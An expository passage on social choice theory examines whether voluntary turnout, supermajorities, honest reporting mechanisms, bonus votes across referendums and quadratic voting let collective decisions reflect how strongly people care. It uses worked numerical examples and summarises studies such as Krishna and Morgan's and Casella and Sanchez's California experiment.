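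In the 60 to 40 example, each opponent has twice as much at stake as each supporter. Suppose opponents also vote at twice the rate, 80% compared with 40% for supporters. The proposal then loses by 32 votes to 24, with about 43% of the vote, and the group avoids a policy that would have lowered its welfare.

Ely didn't explain why turnout should rise by the right amount. If opponents had voted at only 1.4 times the supporters' rate, the proposal would still have won.

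### When a vote is worth casting

Krishna and Morgan (2015), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, supply a reason. In their model, which a 2012 draft of the paper sets out in detail, each person knows how much they stand to gain or lose and how much trouble it would be to vote. They vote if

cost of voting < chance that their vote decides the result × their stake

Suppose a vote has one chance in 1,000 of deciding the result. A supporter with 0.05 at stake votes if the cost of voting is below 0.00005, and an opponent with 0.10 at stake votes if it is below 0.0001. If these costs are spread evenly over a range that starts at zero, opponents are twice as likely to vote. Each side's turnout rate is then proportional to its members' stakes, so counting votes amounts to adding up stakes.

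But the chance of deciding the result isn't quite the same for both sides. An extra vote matters if the other votes are tied, or if the voter's side is one vote behind. When opponents are likely to cast more votes, the proposal is more likely to be one vote behind than one vote ahead, so a supporter's vote is more likely to matter than an opponent's. This encourages supporters to turn out, which Krishna and Morgan call an underdog effect.

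The underdog effect helps whichever side is behind, so it might seem able to rescue a harmful proposal. The following equation shows why it can't:

votes for ÷ votes against = (total gains ÷ total losses) × (chance that a supporter's vote decides ÷ chance that an opponent's does)

Suppose total losses exceed total gains, but the proposal is expected to get more votes. The left side is greater than 1. The first ratio on the right is less than 1, and so is the second, because supporters are ahead and their votes are less likely to change the outcome. The product of the two ratios can't be greater than 1, so the proposal can't be expected to get more votes when total losses exceed total gains. The underdog effect can narrow the margin but cannot reverse it.

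In a large electorate with the proportions of the 60 to 40 example, the approximations in Krishna and Morgan's proof imply that the effect raises the proposal's share from 43% to about 45%. The policy with more expected votes can still lose by chance, but the probability of this approaches zero as the electorate grows. Krishna and Morgan conclude that when voting is voluntary and takes time or effort, majority rule in large elections leads to the utilitarian choice almost every time, so even a side with 10% of the population wins if its members care more than nine times as much as everyone else.

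### What the theorem requires

The theorem holds for any distribution of how strongly people feel, and that distribution can differ between the two sides. It requires the electorate to be large with near certainty, so the 2012 draft excludes cases where the electorate has a fixed chance of staying at some particular size. The conditions on voting costs are much stricter, and Krishna and Morgan show that majorities can choose the worse policy when the theorem's conditions fail.

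One condition is that voting costs follow the same distribution on both sides. If they don't, turnout depends on each person's stake divided by the typical cost on their side. In the 60 to 40 example, total losses are only a third larger than total gains, so the proposal would probably win if voting costs were more than a third higher for opponents than for supporters.

Costs must also be spread fairly evenly near zero. In a large electorate, one vote is so unlikely to change the result that only people with tiny costs vote, and the rest of the distribution has almost no effect. Suppose the fraction of people with costs below c is proportional to the square root of c, so very small costs are especially common. Doubling someone's stake then makes them only about 1.4 times as likely to vote, and the harmful proposal wins. This turnout pattern has the same effect as setting ρ to ½ in Eguia and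 Xefteris's formula.

If very small voting costs are rare, people with strong preferences have too much influence. Suppose the fraction of people with costs below c is proportional to c². Someone with twice as much at stake is then four times as likely to vote. If 60 people would gain 0.05 each and 40 would lose 0.07 each, the proposal would raise total welfare by 0.2 but probably lose. *Linear Voting Rules* (Grüner and Tröger, 2018) cites a 1999 result by Campbell that, in general, the most strongly affected voters dominate large voluntary elections. It also notes that Krishna and Morgan reach a different conclusion by assuming that some people's costs are close to zero.

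Uncertainty about how many people are on each side causes a different problem. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, opponents lose four times as much as supporters gain, and supporters are equally likely to make up any share of the population. Opponents turn out at only twice the supporters' rate, because a vote can matter only if the result is close. With opponents voting at twice the rate, the result will be close only if supporters are about two thirds of the population. Supporters think this is more likely than opponents do, since each person's own preference is some evidence of what others prefer.

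The proposal therefore passes whenever more than two thirds of the population support it, although it raises welfare only if more than four fifths do. In a large electorate, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time. If everyone had to vote, the proposal would pass with any support above one half, and the majority would be wrong 30% of the time. Voluntary voting makes the two rules agree more often here, but not always. Krishna and Morgan prove that they nearly always agree when this uncertainty is small.

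### Supermajorities count the opponents' stakes again

Krishna and Morgan also prove that simple majority is the only rule with this property. When voting is voluntary, requiring a two-thirds vote gives opponents' losses four times the weight of supporters' gains, although a group might expect it to give them only twice the weight.

The extra weight comes from turnout. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal with 3 votes in favour and 1 against is passing, but one more opposing vote makes the count 3 to 2 and defeats it. A supporter's vote can only make or break a tie. When the count is near two thirds, an opponent's vote is therefore about twice as likely as a supporter's to affect the result, so opponents turn out at twice the rate they otherwise would, and the rule then counts each of their votes double. In general, the weight is the square of the ratio that the rule requires. Florida requires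 a three-fifths vote to approve a constitutional amendment, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, which would give opponents' losses 2.25 times the weight of supporters' gains.

This changes the argument for supermajorities. If opponents always lose twice as much as supporters gain, a two-thirds requirement is right when everyone votes. When voting is voluntary and people with more at stake are more likely to vote, a simple majority is enough, and a two-thirds requirement means a proposal needs the support of eight ninths of the population. Manski's threshold has the same problem. It requires 70% of the vote when present welfare is 0.70, which would give opponents' losses about 5.4 times the weight of supporters' gains if voting were voluntary.

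*Generalized majority rules* (Faravelli and Man, 2020) finds that when a group already knows roughly how many people are on each side, a range of required vote shares produces the same welfare as simple majority in the limit of a very large population. For instance, if 60% of people support a proposal and everyone has the same amount at stake, Krishna and Morgan's formula implies that the proposal will almost certainly pass under any required vote share below about 55%. Simple majority is special because it works even when the group doesn't know the split.

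Faravelli and Man also find that in a large enough population, every voting rule does worse than adopting the policy that more people are expected to favour, without a vote. An election takes up people's time and leaves a small chance that the smaller side will win. This is a sensible warning about votes with predictable results, but in their model people differ only in which side they are on and how burdensome they find voting. In the 60 to 40 example, adopting the more popular policy without a vote would be a mistake.

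### Designing a rule for people who may stay at home

Grüner and Tröger ask which rule gives the highest welfare after subtracting the cost of voting. They consider groups of any size whose members' preferences are independent draws from one distribution, and they find that a linear rule is always among the best. Such a rule adopts the proposal if

w₁ × (votes for) − w₂ × (votes against) > t

The weights w₁ and w₂ can differ, and t is the lead the proposal needs. If the weights are equal and t is zero, this is majority rule. In one example with 15 people, the best rule is to adopt the proposal only if it gets at least two more votes than the status quo.

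Some linear rules count only one side's votes. For example, a club could adopt a proposal if at least 20 members vote for it and reject it otherwise. Opponents would then have no reason to vote. Grüner and Tröger use a rule like this to show that full turnout is never best, because if everyone is voting, counting only the supporters leads to the same decision without requiring opponents to vote.

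The usual quorum rules aren't linear, because they require both a majority and a minimum number of votes. Suppose a club of 100 requires 50 members to vote, and 45 would vote for a proposal and 30 against. The proposal passes if the opponents vote, since turnout is 75, but fails if they stay away, since turnout is only 45. The people who abstain may then be the ones who care most, the reverse of what Ely expected. A group that wants turnout to show how much people care should avoid rules that give members this reason to abstain.

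### Why people vote

The most obvious problem with the theory is that it predicts far too little turnout. Suppose a city of a million people is split as in the 60 to 40 example, and voting costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.01. Even the highest cost is only a fifth of what a supporter would gain. About 445 of the 600,000 supporters and 540 of the 400,000 opponents would vote according to Krishna and Morgan's equations, a turnout of about 0.1%. In many national elections, more than half the electorate votes.

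Most of those voters must have some other reason, such as altruism. According to *Altruism and Voting*, someone who cares about everybody's welfare may think a vote worthwhile even in a huge electorate, because as the electorate grows, a vote is less likely to decide the result but could help more people. But whether this person votes depends on how much good they think the policy would do for society, which may have little to do with their own stake. If supporters of the 60 to 40 proposal wrongly believed it would benefit everyone, they might turn out in greater numbers than the people it would hurt.

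Duty and social pressure also bring people to the polls. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter that showed whether they and their neighbours had voted in past elections and promised an updated list after the primary. Turnout was about 38% in these households and about 30% in households that got no letter, even though the letter did not change what people stood to gain or lose from the result.

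Voting out of duty or habit doesn't favour either side if it is equally common on both, but it makes the result depend less on how much people care. Suppose there are 60 supporters and 40 opponents, and half of each side always votes out of duty or habit. Of the rest, 10% of supporters and 20% of opponents vote because of their stakes. The proposal wins by 33 votes to 24, even though opponents in this second group are twice as likely to vote as supporters.

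High turnout also limits how much strong feelings can change the result. To defeat the proposal, opponents must vote at more than one and a half times the supporters' rate, which is impossible once two thirds of supporters vote. The limit is much tighter when only a few people would lose from the proposal. Even if all 50 neighbours of the proposed waste plant voted, they could win only if fewer than 50 of the other 950 residents did. So voluntary voting is least likely to protect the small groups that majority rule treats worst, unless very few other people vote.

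Stakes seem to affect turnout in local politics. In a 2022 study, Andrew Hall and Jesse Yoder linked property records to voting records in Ohio and North Carolina. They found that people became more likely to vote in local elections after buying a home, and that the increase was nearly twice as large when a zoning question was on the ballot. This is good evidence for Ely's conjecture, since zoning decisions can affect home values.

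But it doesn't show that turnout rises in proportion to welfare. In the imagined vote on taller buildings in Cambridge, the renters would need to vote at more than nine times the homeowners' rate to win, and they start at a disadvantage if owning a home itself makes people more likely to vote.

Income makes this worse, because richer people generally vote more than poorer people. Someone who can't leave work or has nobody to mind the children may stay at home despite having a lot to lose. Small obstacles can also keep people from voting. Los Angeles County reduced its number of polling places for California's 2003 recall election, and Henry Brady and John McNulty found that changing a person's polling place lowered turnout by nearly two percentage points, even after counting those who switched to voting by post. A change that small will rarely decide an election, but an obstacle that falls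 mainly on one side violates the condition that voting be equally hard for both sides.

People may also abstain for reasons that are easy to mistake for indifference. *Aggregating Information by Voting* considers a citizen who leaves a decision to others because those others may know more. *How Wellbeing Affects Voting* mentions a worry that people may become less interested in politics as they grow more satisfied with their lives. If so, satisfied people might not vote even when a proposal could harm them greatly.

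Even in laboratory experiments, which can control stakes and costs, people don't always behave as the theory predicts. In *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024), an experiment on two-tier elections, people in the majority voted more than predicted and people in the minority voted less, which raised the majority's welfare and lowered the minority's. In the city of a million, Krishna and Morgan's model predicts that opponents will vote at about 1.8 times the supporters' rate. If being outnumbered discouraged a fifth of the opponents who would otherwise vote, the proposal would win.

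### Compulsory voting

Compulsory voting removes whatever turnout reveals about intensity, and the majority then picks the better policy only if the population is concordant. It also removes differences in turnout that have nothing to do with intensity. Whether a group gains from making people vote depends on which of these is larger. The 60 to 40 example shows how much the result can vary:

| Who votes | Votes for | Votes against | Proposal's share |
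|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 40% of supporters, 80% of opponents, because of their stakes | 24 | 32 | 43% |
| Half of each side from duty, and a few more because of their stakes | 33 | 24 | 58% |
| 60% of supporters, 40% of opponents, because opponents are poorer | 36 | 16 | 69% |

Voluntary voting gives the better result only in the second row. In the last row, it turns a moderate win for a harmful proposal into a landslide.

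Australia's experience shows that non-voters can differ a good deal from voters. The political scientist Anthony Fowler estimated in 2013 that compulsory voting had raised turnout there by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 points. A follower of Ely could say that the extra voters cared less and diluted the votes of people who cared more. But Labor drew much of its support from the working class, so it is at least as plausible that many of these voters had stayed home because voting was harder for them. We can't tell from the election results alone which explanation is right.

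Theoretical arguments against compulsory voting are mostly about its costs. Grüner and Tröger show that when voting costs are small, letting people abstain raises welfare under any linear rule whose majority requirement would be the right one if everyone voted. They also describe a result by Tilman Börgers that favours voluntary voting when both policies are equally likely to be popular. Each additional voter makes everyone else's vote less likely to decide the outcome, a harm the voter ignores.

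Stefan Krasa and Mattias Polborn found that this conclusion can reverse when one policy is much more likely to be popular. Too few people then vote, and paying people to vote raises welfare. *On the Benefits of Costly Voting* finds that voluntary voting is better in large elections where voters all want the same thing but have different information. In a dispute between winners and losers, however, voters want different things.

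A group could avoid much of the burden of compulsory voting by requiring only a random sample of its members to vote, as Manski suggests. The vote share in a sample of 2,000 would usually be within about two percentage points of the share if every member voted.

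## Whether people can be asked how much a policy matters to them

A vote, whether by everyone or by a random sample, shows which policy people prefer but not how much each of them has at stake. A group could also ask people directly how much they have at stake, but people who know how the group will use their answers have a reason to answer untruthfully.

### Why everyone would claim the highest stake

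Suppose an official asks everyone in the 60 to 40 example how much they would gain or lose, accepts any answer from −1 to 1, and adopts the proposal if the sum is positive. If everyone is honest, the sum is 3 − 4, or −1, and the proposal fails. If one supporter claims a gain of 1 instead of 0.05, the sum rises to −0.05, and a second false claim makes it positive. Opponents can exaggerate too. There is no penalty for exaggerating, and it can only move the result towards the policy a person prefers, so everyone should claim the largest gain or loss allowed. The sum is then 60 − 40, and the proposal passes as it would in an ordinary vote. Narrowing the range to between −0.10 and 0.10 doesn't help, because the sum is then 6 − 4 and the proposal still passes.

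A cleverer formula can't solve the problem if it must treat people alike and make honesty each person's best choice whatever the others report. Schmitz and Tröger prove this roughly as follows:

1. Hold everyone else's reports fixed, and suppose that a supporter who reports 0.30 gives the proposal a better chance than one who reports 0.05. A supporter who would really gain 0.05 then has a reason to report 0.30. To remove that reason, the rule must give the proposal the same chance after either report.
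2. The same goes for opponents. By changing the size of one report at a time, we can get from any set of reports to any other with the same people on each side, and the result never changes.
3. Because the rule treats people alike, it makes no difference who is on each side. Only the number of supporters can matter.

Asking for amounts doesn't help the official. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted votes avoid this result only because someone other than the voter sets the weights. Turnout can reveal something about stakes because voting takes time and effort, while making a claim on a form takes almost none.

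### Which of the honest rules is best

Majority rule is one of many rules that use only the number of supporters. Schmitz and Tröger prove that when the two policies are interchangeable before people learn what they prefer, one of the best of these rules is to choose a policy if at least m people prefer it, for some number m, and otherwise toss a coin. Majority rule sets m just above half the number of people. It is the best choice if, wherever we draw the line between narrow and wide majorities, the narrow ones have at least as much at stake on average as the minorities they defeat.

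That condition holds when people's interests are independent or tend to move together. It fails in the earlier niche policy example, where the group does better by tossing a coin unless all three voters agree.

The group can do better still if it accepts a weaker kind of honesty, in which telling the truth is best for each person as long as everyone else does too. Schmitz and Tröger describe a rule that adopts B if an odd number of the three voters support it. A single supporter can therefore win, and two supporters lose to a single opponent. For the niche policy, the expected improvements in total welfare over a coin toss are:

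| Rule | Expected improvement |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | 1.04 |
| Coin toss unless all three agree | 1.10 |
| Adopt B if an odd number support it | 1.15 |
| Planner who knows everyone's utility | 1.29 |

Under the odd-number rule, a voter who knows only her own preference gets her way 82% of the time if she votes honestly and 18% of the time if she lies. But if she learned that exactly one of the others supported B, she could get B only by voting against it. No sensible committee would rely on such a rule, and its result still doesn't depend on how strongly people say they feel.

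When people's interests are independent, requiring only the weaker kind of honesty does not raise the group's expected welfare. A supporter's report can affect only the chance of getting B, so all supporters, however strongly they feel, would send whichever report makes that chance highest. A rule that gets honest reports must therefore give them all the same chance on average. Expected welfare then depends only on how often people get their way, which is most often under majority rule.

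### Adding up reported values or holding a referendum

Governments ask people how much a policy matters to them anyway. In one common form of cost–benefit analysis, researchers survey people about how much they would pay to have a policy or to avoid it, and add up the answers. *Cost Benefit Analyses versus Referenda* (Osborne and Turner, 2010) compares this method with a vote, and begins with the usual assumption that people answer surveys honestly.

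If people know their own gains and losses, and their answers are on a common scale, the survey always identifies the policy with the greater total welfare. The survey result would be against the 60 to 40 proposal, which a referendum would pass. Comparing the survey with a referendum gives a different result when people want the same thing but some don't know which policy will achieve it.

Suppose a school district is considering a new timetable. It will work either well or badly for everyone, and each family will gain 1 unit if it works well and lose 1 if it works badly. Thirty families have lived with the timetable elsewhere and know which it will be. The other 100 think there is a 0.3 chance that it will work badly, so they each expect to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Honest reports give these totals:

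| The timetable will work | 30 informed families | 100 uninformed families | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | +30 | +40 | +70 | Adopt |
| Badly | −30 | +40 | +10 | Adopt |

The survey leads the district to adopt the timetable in either state. Three times in ten this is a mistake that leaves each of the 130 families 1 unit worse off, even though 30 of them knew it would be a mistake and reported this. In general, honest reports lead to this mistake when the number of informed people is less than 1 − 2α times the number of uninformed people, where α is the probability of the less likely state. In this example, the mistake occurs when fewer than 40 families are informed.

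In a referendum, an uninformed family can reason that the informed families will vote for whichever policy is better. Its vote could change the result only by overturning theirs, so it does best to stay at home. The informed families then win by 30 votes to none, and the district makes the right choice in both cases. Osborne and Turner show that uninformed people should sometimes vote to cancel out others whose minds are made up. If another 20 families wanted the timetable however it worked and another 10 opposed it regardless, the uninformed families should cast ten more votes against it than for it, so that the informed families still decide the result.

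This is a lot to expect of voters. If 31 of the 100 uninformed families voted for the timetable because it would probably work, they would outvote the 30 who knew that it wouldn't. Some evidence suggests that uninformed people do abstain. Osborne and Turner cite David Lassen's 2005 study of a Copenhagen referendum on decentralising city services. Residents of the districts chosen for a pilot scheme knew more about the proposal and were more likely to vote. By one estimate, being informed raised a person's chance of voting by 20 percentage points. But uninformed residents may have stayed at home because the question didn't interest them, rather than because they trusted better-informed neighbours.

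If people exaggerate, the survey and the referendum would choose the same policy. Suppose the survey accepts reports from −10 to 10, and informed families report 10 or −10. Uninformed families would want to avoid swaying the result, so they could each report between 0 and 0.1, too little for all 100 together to outweigh one informed family. The district would choose correctly, as in the referendum. In the 60 to 40 example, however, every supporter would report 10 and every opponent −10, and the harmful proposal would pass.

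Osborne and Turner find it somewhat plausible that people answer surveys honestly. This is most plausible for people in a large sample who have no strong interest in the policy. The people with the most at stake, whose answers affect the total most, also have the most reason to exaggerate.

Even honest answers may change when people have time to think. Osborne and Turner describe a study in which Macmillan and colleagues asked people to value a scheme that would compensate farmers for damage by migrating geese. When the researchers gave some respondents a week to think and talk it over, about a third changed their answers, mostly to lower values.

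### Why money values are not utilities

Surveys usually ask for answers in money, which looks like a common scale. But what people would pay depends on how much they have. For a small change, a person's willingness to pay is roughly the change in their utility divided by the utility of an extra dollar to them. Suppose the 60 supporters are better off than the 40 opponents, so that an extra $100 matters a quarter as much to them:

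| | Change in utility | Utility of an extra $100 | Value per person | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | +0.05 | 0.005 | +$1,000 | +$60,000 |
| Opponents | −0.10 | 0.020 | −$500 | −$20,000 |

In money, the proposal's benefits are three times its costs. In utility, it still lowers the group's total by 1. Here nobody has exaggerated.

Nyborg and Spangen (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Democratic Ideal*, list the assumptions an analyst must make to treat total willingness to pay as total happiness. The measure must be cardinal and comparable between people, an extra unit of income must be worth the same to everyone, and utility must be the same thing as happiness. They point out that economic theory implies none of these assumptions.

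The textbook defence of adding up money values is that the winners could compensate the losers. In the example, if each supporter gave up $400, each opponent could receive $600, and everyone would be better off than under the status quo. This is an excellent argument for a proposal that includes the payments, but Nyborg and Spangen doubt that it has any force when the payments won't be made.

Officials could correct the figures by multiplying each person's answer by the value of an extra dollar to that person, but they would need a common scale of utility. Without such a correction, a rule that decides by the money total favours whatever the rich want. Nyborg and Spangen describe a bill, introduced in the US Congress in 1995 but never passed, that would have barred federal agencies from issuing major rules unless the benefits exceeded the costs.

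### A bonus vote across several referendums

A group can give people a reason to be honest without using money if it has several decisions to make. People can then gain influence over one decision only by giving up influence over another. Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, propose a very plain version:

1. The group holds several unrelated referendums at the same time.
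2. Everyone casts one regular vote in each.
3. Everyone also gets one bonus vote to add to their regular vote in any one referendum.
4. In each referendum, the side with more votes of both kinds wins.

Suppose the 60 to 40 proposal is on the ballot with two others, and all 40 opponents use their bonus votes against it, giving them 80 votes. The proposal fails unless at least 20 of the 60 supporters care enough about it to use their bonus votes for it. Nobody can gain by voting for the policy they like less, and people who claim that everything is important still have only one bonus vote each.

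If the referendums all arouse similar feelings, voters should use the bonus vote where they have the most at stake. If one issue attracts more bonus votes than another, an extra vote is less likely to decide it, so someone with nearly as much at stake in the other should use the bonus vote there. In one of Casella and Gelman's examples, voters should choose the issue with fewer bonus votes if it matters to them at least 89% as much as the other. They show that the scheme can beat majority rule even if voters ignore this and choose the issue they care about most.

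The bonus vote makes a person more likely to win the referendum they use it on but less likely to win the others, where other people's bonus votes count against them. If the bonus vote is worth too much, the harm outweighs the gain. Casella and Gelman first assume that each person is equally likely to be on either side and that the amounts at stake are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. With three referendums, the scheme then raises expected welfare as long as the bonus vote is worth less than four regular votes. The best value is one regular vote, which makes the improvement over a coin toss 6% larger than under majority rule.

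When the two sides of a large electorate are similar, this gain is tiny for each person because chance differences between the sides nearly cancel out. The gain is larger when one side has more at stake on average. Suppose each proposal divides a large electorate evenly, but one side has an average of 0.10 at stake and the other 0.05. Majority rule is then no better than a coin toss, while the side with more at stake is almost certain to win if it casts more of the bonus votes. If we count winners' stakes and give losers nothing, average utility is a third higher with bonus votes than under majority rule.

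Casella and Gelman prove that the more affected side casts more bonus votes if high stakes are consistently more common on that side. They found exceptions only by searching for them. These involved many referendums, and the less affected side included a few people who cared intensely and many who hardly cared.

A single bonus vote worth one regular vote can't protect a small minority. A group that makes up less than a third of voters loses even if all its members use the bonus vote and nobody on the other side does. The waste plant's neighbours could win only if the bonus vote were worth more than 18 regular votes. Casella and Gelman show that voters given several bonus votes may put them all on one issue, which has the same effect as a single, heavier bonus vote.

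### Buying votes with money

When a group faces only one decision, money is the only thing its members can trade against it. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out how charges can give people a reason to report honestly. Suppose Ann would pay $30 to have B, while Ben would pay $10 and Cat $15 to avoid it. Without Ann, the group would keep A. Her report brings the total to +$5, so the group chooses B and she pays the $25 that it costs the other two. If B were worth only $20 to her, exaggerating enough to change the decision would make her pay $25 for it.

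*Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) lists collusion and bankruptcy among the scheme's problems. If Ann and a friend colluded by each claiming a gain of $100, neither claim alone would change the result, so neither of them would pay anything.

Quadratic voting is a simpler way to charge for influence. Weyl, an economist, proposed it in 2012, building on work on public goods from the 1970s (Posner and Weyl, *Quadratic voting and the public good*). People buy votes, and v votes cost v² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The side with more votes wins, and the group can then share the money equally among all its members.

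The square makes people buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake. Each further vote costs about 2v dollars, and a person keeps buying until that equals the value of the vote:

2v = (chance that one more vote decides the result) × (value of winning)

If the chance is the same for everyone, someone who values winning twice as much buys twice as many votes. A flat price per vote wouldn't have this effect, because anyone who found the first vote worth buying would want as many as possible.

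Suppose everyone in the 60 to 40 example has the same income, and one more vote is worth $2 to each supporter and $4 to each opponent. Each supporter buys one vote for $1, and each opponent buys two for $4. The proposal loses by 80 votes to 60, as the utilitarian rule requires. More generally, Casella and Sanchez report that Steven Lalley and Weyl proved that if people's values are independent and everyone knows how those values are distributed, nearly all voters in a large population buy votes in proportion to their values, and the side with the greater total value wins.

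Unlike the bonus vote, this can protect a very small group. If incomes are equal and each of the other 950 residents buys one vote, the waste plant's 50 neighbours would buy 30 votes each and win by 1,500 to 950. But each neighbour would pay 900 times as much as another resident to keep the status quo. In the 60 to 40 example, the group collects $220 and returns $2.20 to everyone. The opponents each lose $1.80 defeating a proposal that would have hurt them, while the supporters each gain $1.20 even though their proposal failed. People could be tempted to make threatening proposals for the sake of the refund.

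### Do paid votes favour the rich?

In *Voting Squared* (2015), Posner and Weyl present quadratic voting as a cure for the tyranny of the majority. They argue that the usual remedies, including supermajority rules, weighted votes and rights protected by courts, "all badly misfire", for instance by creating gridlock or corruption. They also argue that quadratic voting should improve equity.

One objection is that people buy votes in proportion to what they would pay rather than what they have at stake. If the supporters in the 60 to 40 example would pay $1,000 each to pass the proposal and the opponents would pay $500 each to defeat it, each supporter buys twice as many votes as each opponent. The harmful proposal then wins by three to one, a larger margin than in an ordinary vote.

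How much this matters depends on whether the issue divides rich from poor. If each income group contains the same mix of supporters and opponents with the same stakes, the rich buy too many votes, but this raises both sides' totals by the same proportion and the better policy still wins. The worse policy can win when the issue divides the groups, as a tax might. Suppose 90 poor people would each gain 0.01 from a tax and 10 rich people would each lose 0.05. The total gain is 0.9 and the total loss is 0.5, so the tax wins under both majority rule and the utilitarian rule. But if a dollar matters a tenth as much to the rich as to the poor, each rich person buys 50 times as many votes as a poor person, and the tax loses by more than five to one.

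The group could charge poorer people less, but it would then have to judge how much a dollar is worth to people at each income, which quadratic voting was supposed to avoid. Many people would also object to paying for votes even if everyone had the same income. Both objections are strong enough to rule out paid votes for public decisions, at least where incomes differ as much as they do in most countries.

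### A fixed budget of votes

Quadratic voting can also work without money. Each person gets the same number of credits, often called voices, to divide among several proposals, and casting v votes on a proposal uses v² voices. Someone with 100 voices could cast 10 votes on one proposal, 8 on one and 6 on another, or 5 on each of four. Wealth gives no advantage, and each extra vote on a proposal uses more voices than the last, which discourages people from putting all their voices into one proposal.

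Casella and Sanchez give a simple model of how people would vote. If a voter thinks that every extra vote has the same chance of mattering on any proposal, the best number of votes to cast is in proportion to

stake in this proposal ÷ √(sum of the squares of the voter's stakes in all the proposals)

The denominator measures how much the voter has at stake on the whole ballot. If it is about the same for everyone, the side with the greater total stake wins each proposal. Casella and Sanchez warn that the assumption of a constant chance generally isn't true when everyone votes strategically, though the error may be too small for voters to notice.

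The denominator matters more, because a fixed budget shows which issues matter most to a person, but not whether they matter more to that person than to anyone else. Suppose Ann has stakes of 0.06 and 0.08 in two proposals, and Ben has stakes of 0.006 and 0.008. With 100 voices each, both cast 6 votes on the first proposal and 8 on the second, although Ann has ten times as much to gain or lose. Relative utilitarianism has the same weakness. Both methods can also be manipulated. An organiser who wanted the waste plant could put a second proposal on the ballot that threatened the same 50 neighbours, who would then have to divide their voices between the two.

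Small groups get less protection than they do from paid votes. If the other 950 residents spread their voices evenly over the ballot, the 50 neighbours could defeat the plant only by using all their voices against it, and only with more than 361 proposals on the ballot.

### A test on four California propositions

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked about four propositions then being prepared for the state's November ballot: allowing bilingual classes in public schools, making state police report undocumented immigrants, requiring teachers to work longer before getting tenure, and requiring a public vote on large infrastructure projects. Respondents said how they would vote, then divided 100 points among the propositions by how important each was to them.

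The researchers then assigned people at random to one of the two schemes. After they removed careless or incomplete responses, 306 people had a bonus vote and 313 had a simplified form of quadratic voting. The quadratic voting group could cast one ordinary vote on each of the four propositions, or stronger votes on fewer of them, up to a single vote worth two ordinary ones. To make the choices matter, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

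In both groups, all four results were the same as under majority rule. The smaller side gave more points in total than the larger side in only one case, the immigration proposition in the bonus-vote group, which lost by 129 votes to 125. The bonus votes should have reversed this result, but the proposition still lost, by 181 to 170. Some supporters who ranked it first used their bonus vote elsewhere, and some opponents who cared more about another proposition used theirs against it. The numbers were small enough for this to be chance.

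One set of votes says little about how a scheme usually performs, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 elections for each group by drawing respondents at random, with repeats allowed. They measured success as a share of the surplus, meaning the greatest possible improvement over a coin toss, with points standing for utility. When the simulated voters used their votes as the real respondents had, the results were:

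| | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 35% |
| Share of the surplus under majority rule | 72% | 95% |
| Share of the surplus under the new scheme | 80% | 98% |
| Elections with a minority win in which total points fell | 28% | 36% |

A win for the smaller side would have been the better result much more often on some propositions than on others. On immigration, this was true in 52% of the elections drawn from the bonus-vote group and 18% of those drawn from the other group. On bilingual education, the figures were 24% and 12%, and on the other two propositions they were 5% or less.

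Both schemes therefore raised average welfare modestly, but their average shares of the surplus weren't statistically significantly different from majority rule's. Majority rule already did well, as Pivato would expect, because on most of these propositions the side with more voters also had more points. The room for improvement was mainly in the closest contest.

The table can't show which scheme is better, because majority rule happened to work less well in the bonus-vote group. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the two groups and modelled how people would vote, majority rule captured about 90% of the surplus, the bonus vote 94% and quadratic voting 97%. The minority won 34% of elections under quadratic voting and 18% under the bonus vote. Under either scheme, about one in seven minority wins reduced welfare.

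People didn't use their votes quite as the theory recommends. About three quarters put the bonus vote on the proposition they had given the most points. Under quadratic voting, 40% chose the single strong vote, although only 24% should have, based on their points. Adding a compulsory ordinary vote on every proposition made up for much of this. In simulations based on people's actual choices, 17% of minority wins lowered welfare with the compulsory vote, compared with 36% without it.

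The study is good evidence that ordinary people can use these schemes without making results worse on average. It is weaker evidence about total welfare, because everyone had 100 points. A respondent whose parents might be deported could give the immigration proposition no more points than someone who was just uninterested in the other three. Respondents also had no particular reason to divide their points carefully.

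### Other tests and uses

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of measuring stakes, because the researchers decide how much money each participant wins if a vote goes their way. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested storable votes, which people can save from one decision to use on another. Participants cast more votes on decisions worth more to them. They didn't follow the exact theoretical strategies, which are hard to calculate, yet the group's winnings were close to the theoretical prediction. This is encouraging for a real electorate, where few voters would calculate a strategy.

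Outside the laboratory, people have mostly used fixed budgets to set priorities. In a 2017 study, David Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned people to surveys using either quadratic voting or ordinary rating scales, and found some evidence that quadratic voting showed more clearly what the most strongly motivated respondents wanted. In 2019, Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives each received 100 tokens to decide by quadratic voting which spending bills to put first. A fixed budget requires several issues that voters can trade off against one another. A town voting only on whether to build a road would instead have to charge money for extra votes or rely on what it can find out about the road's effects.
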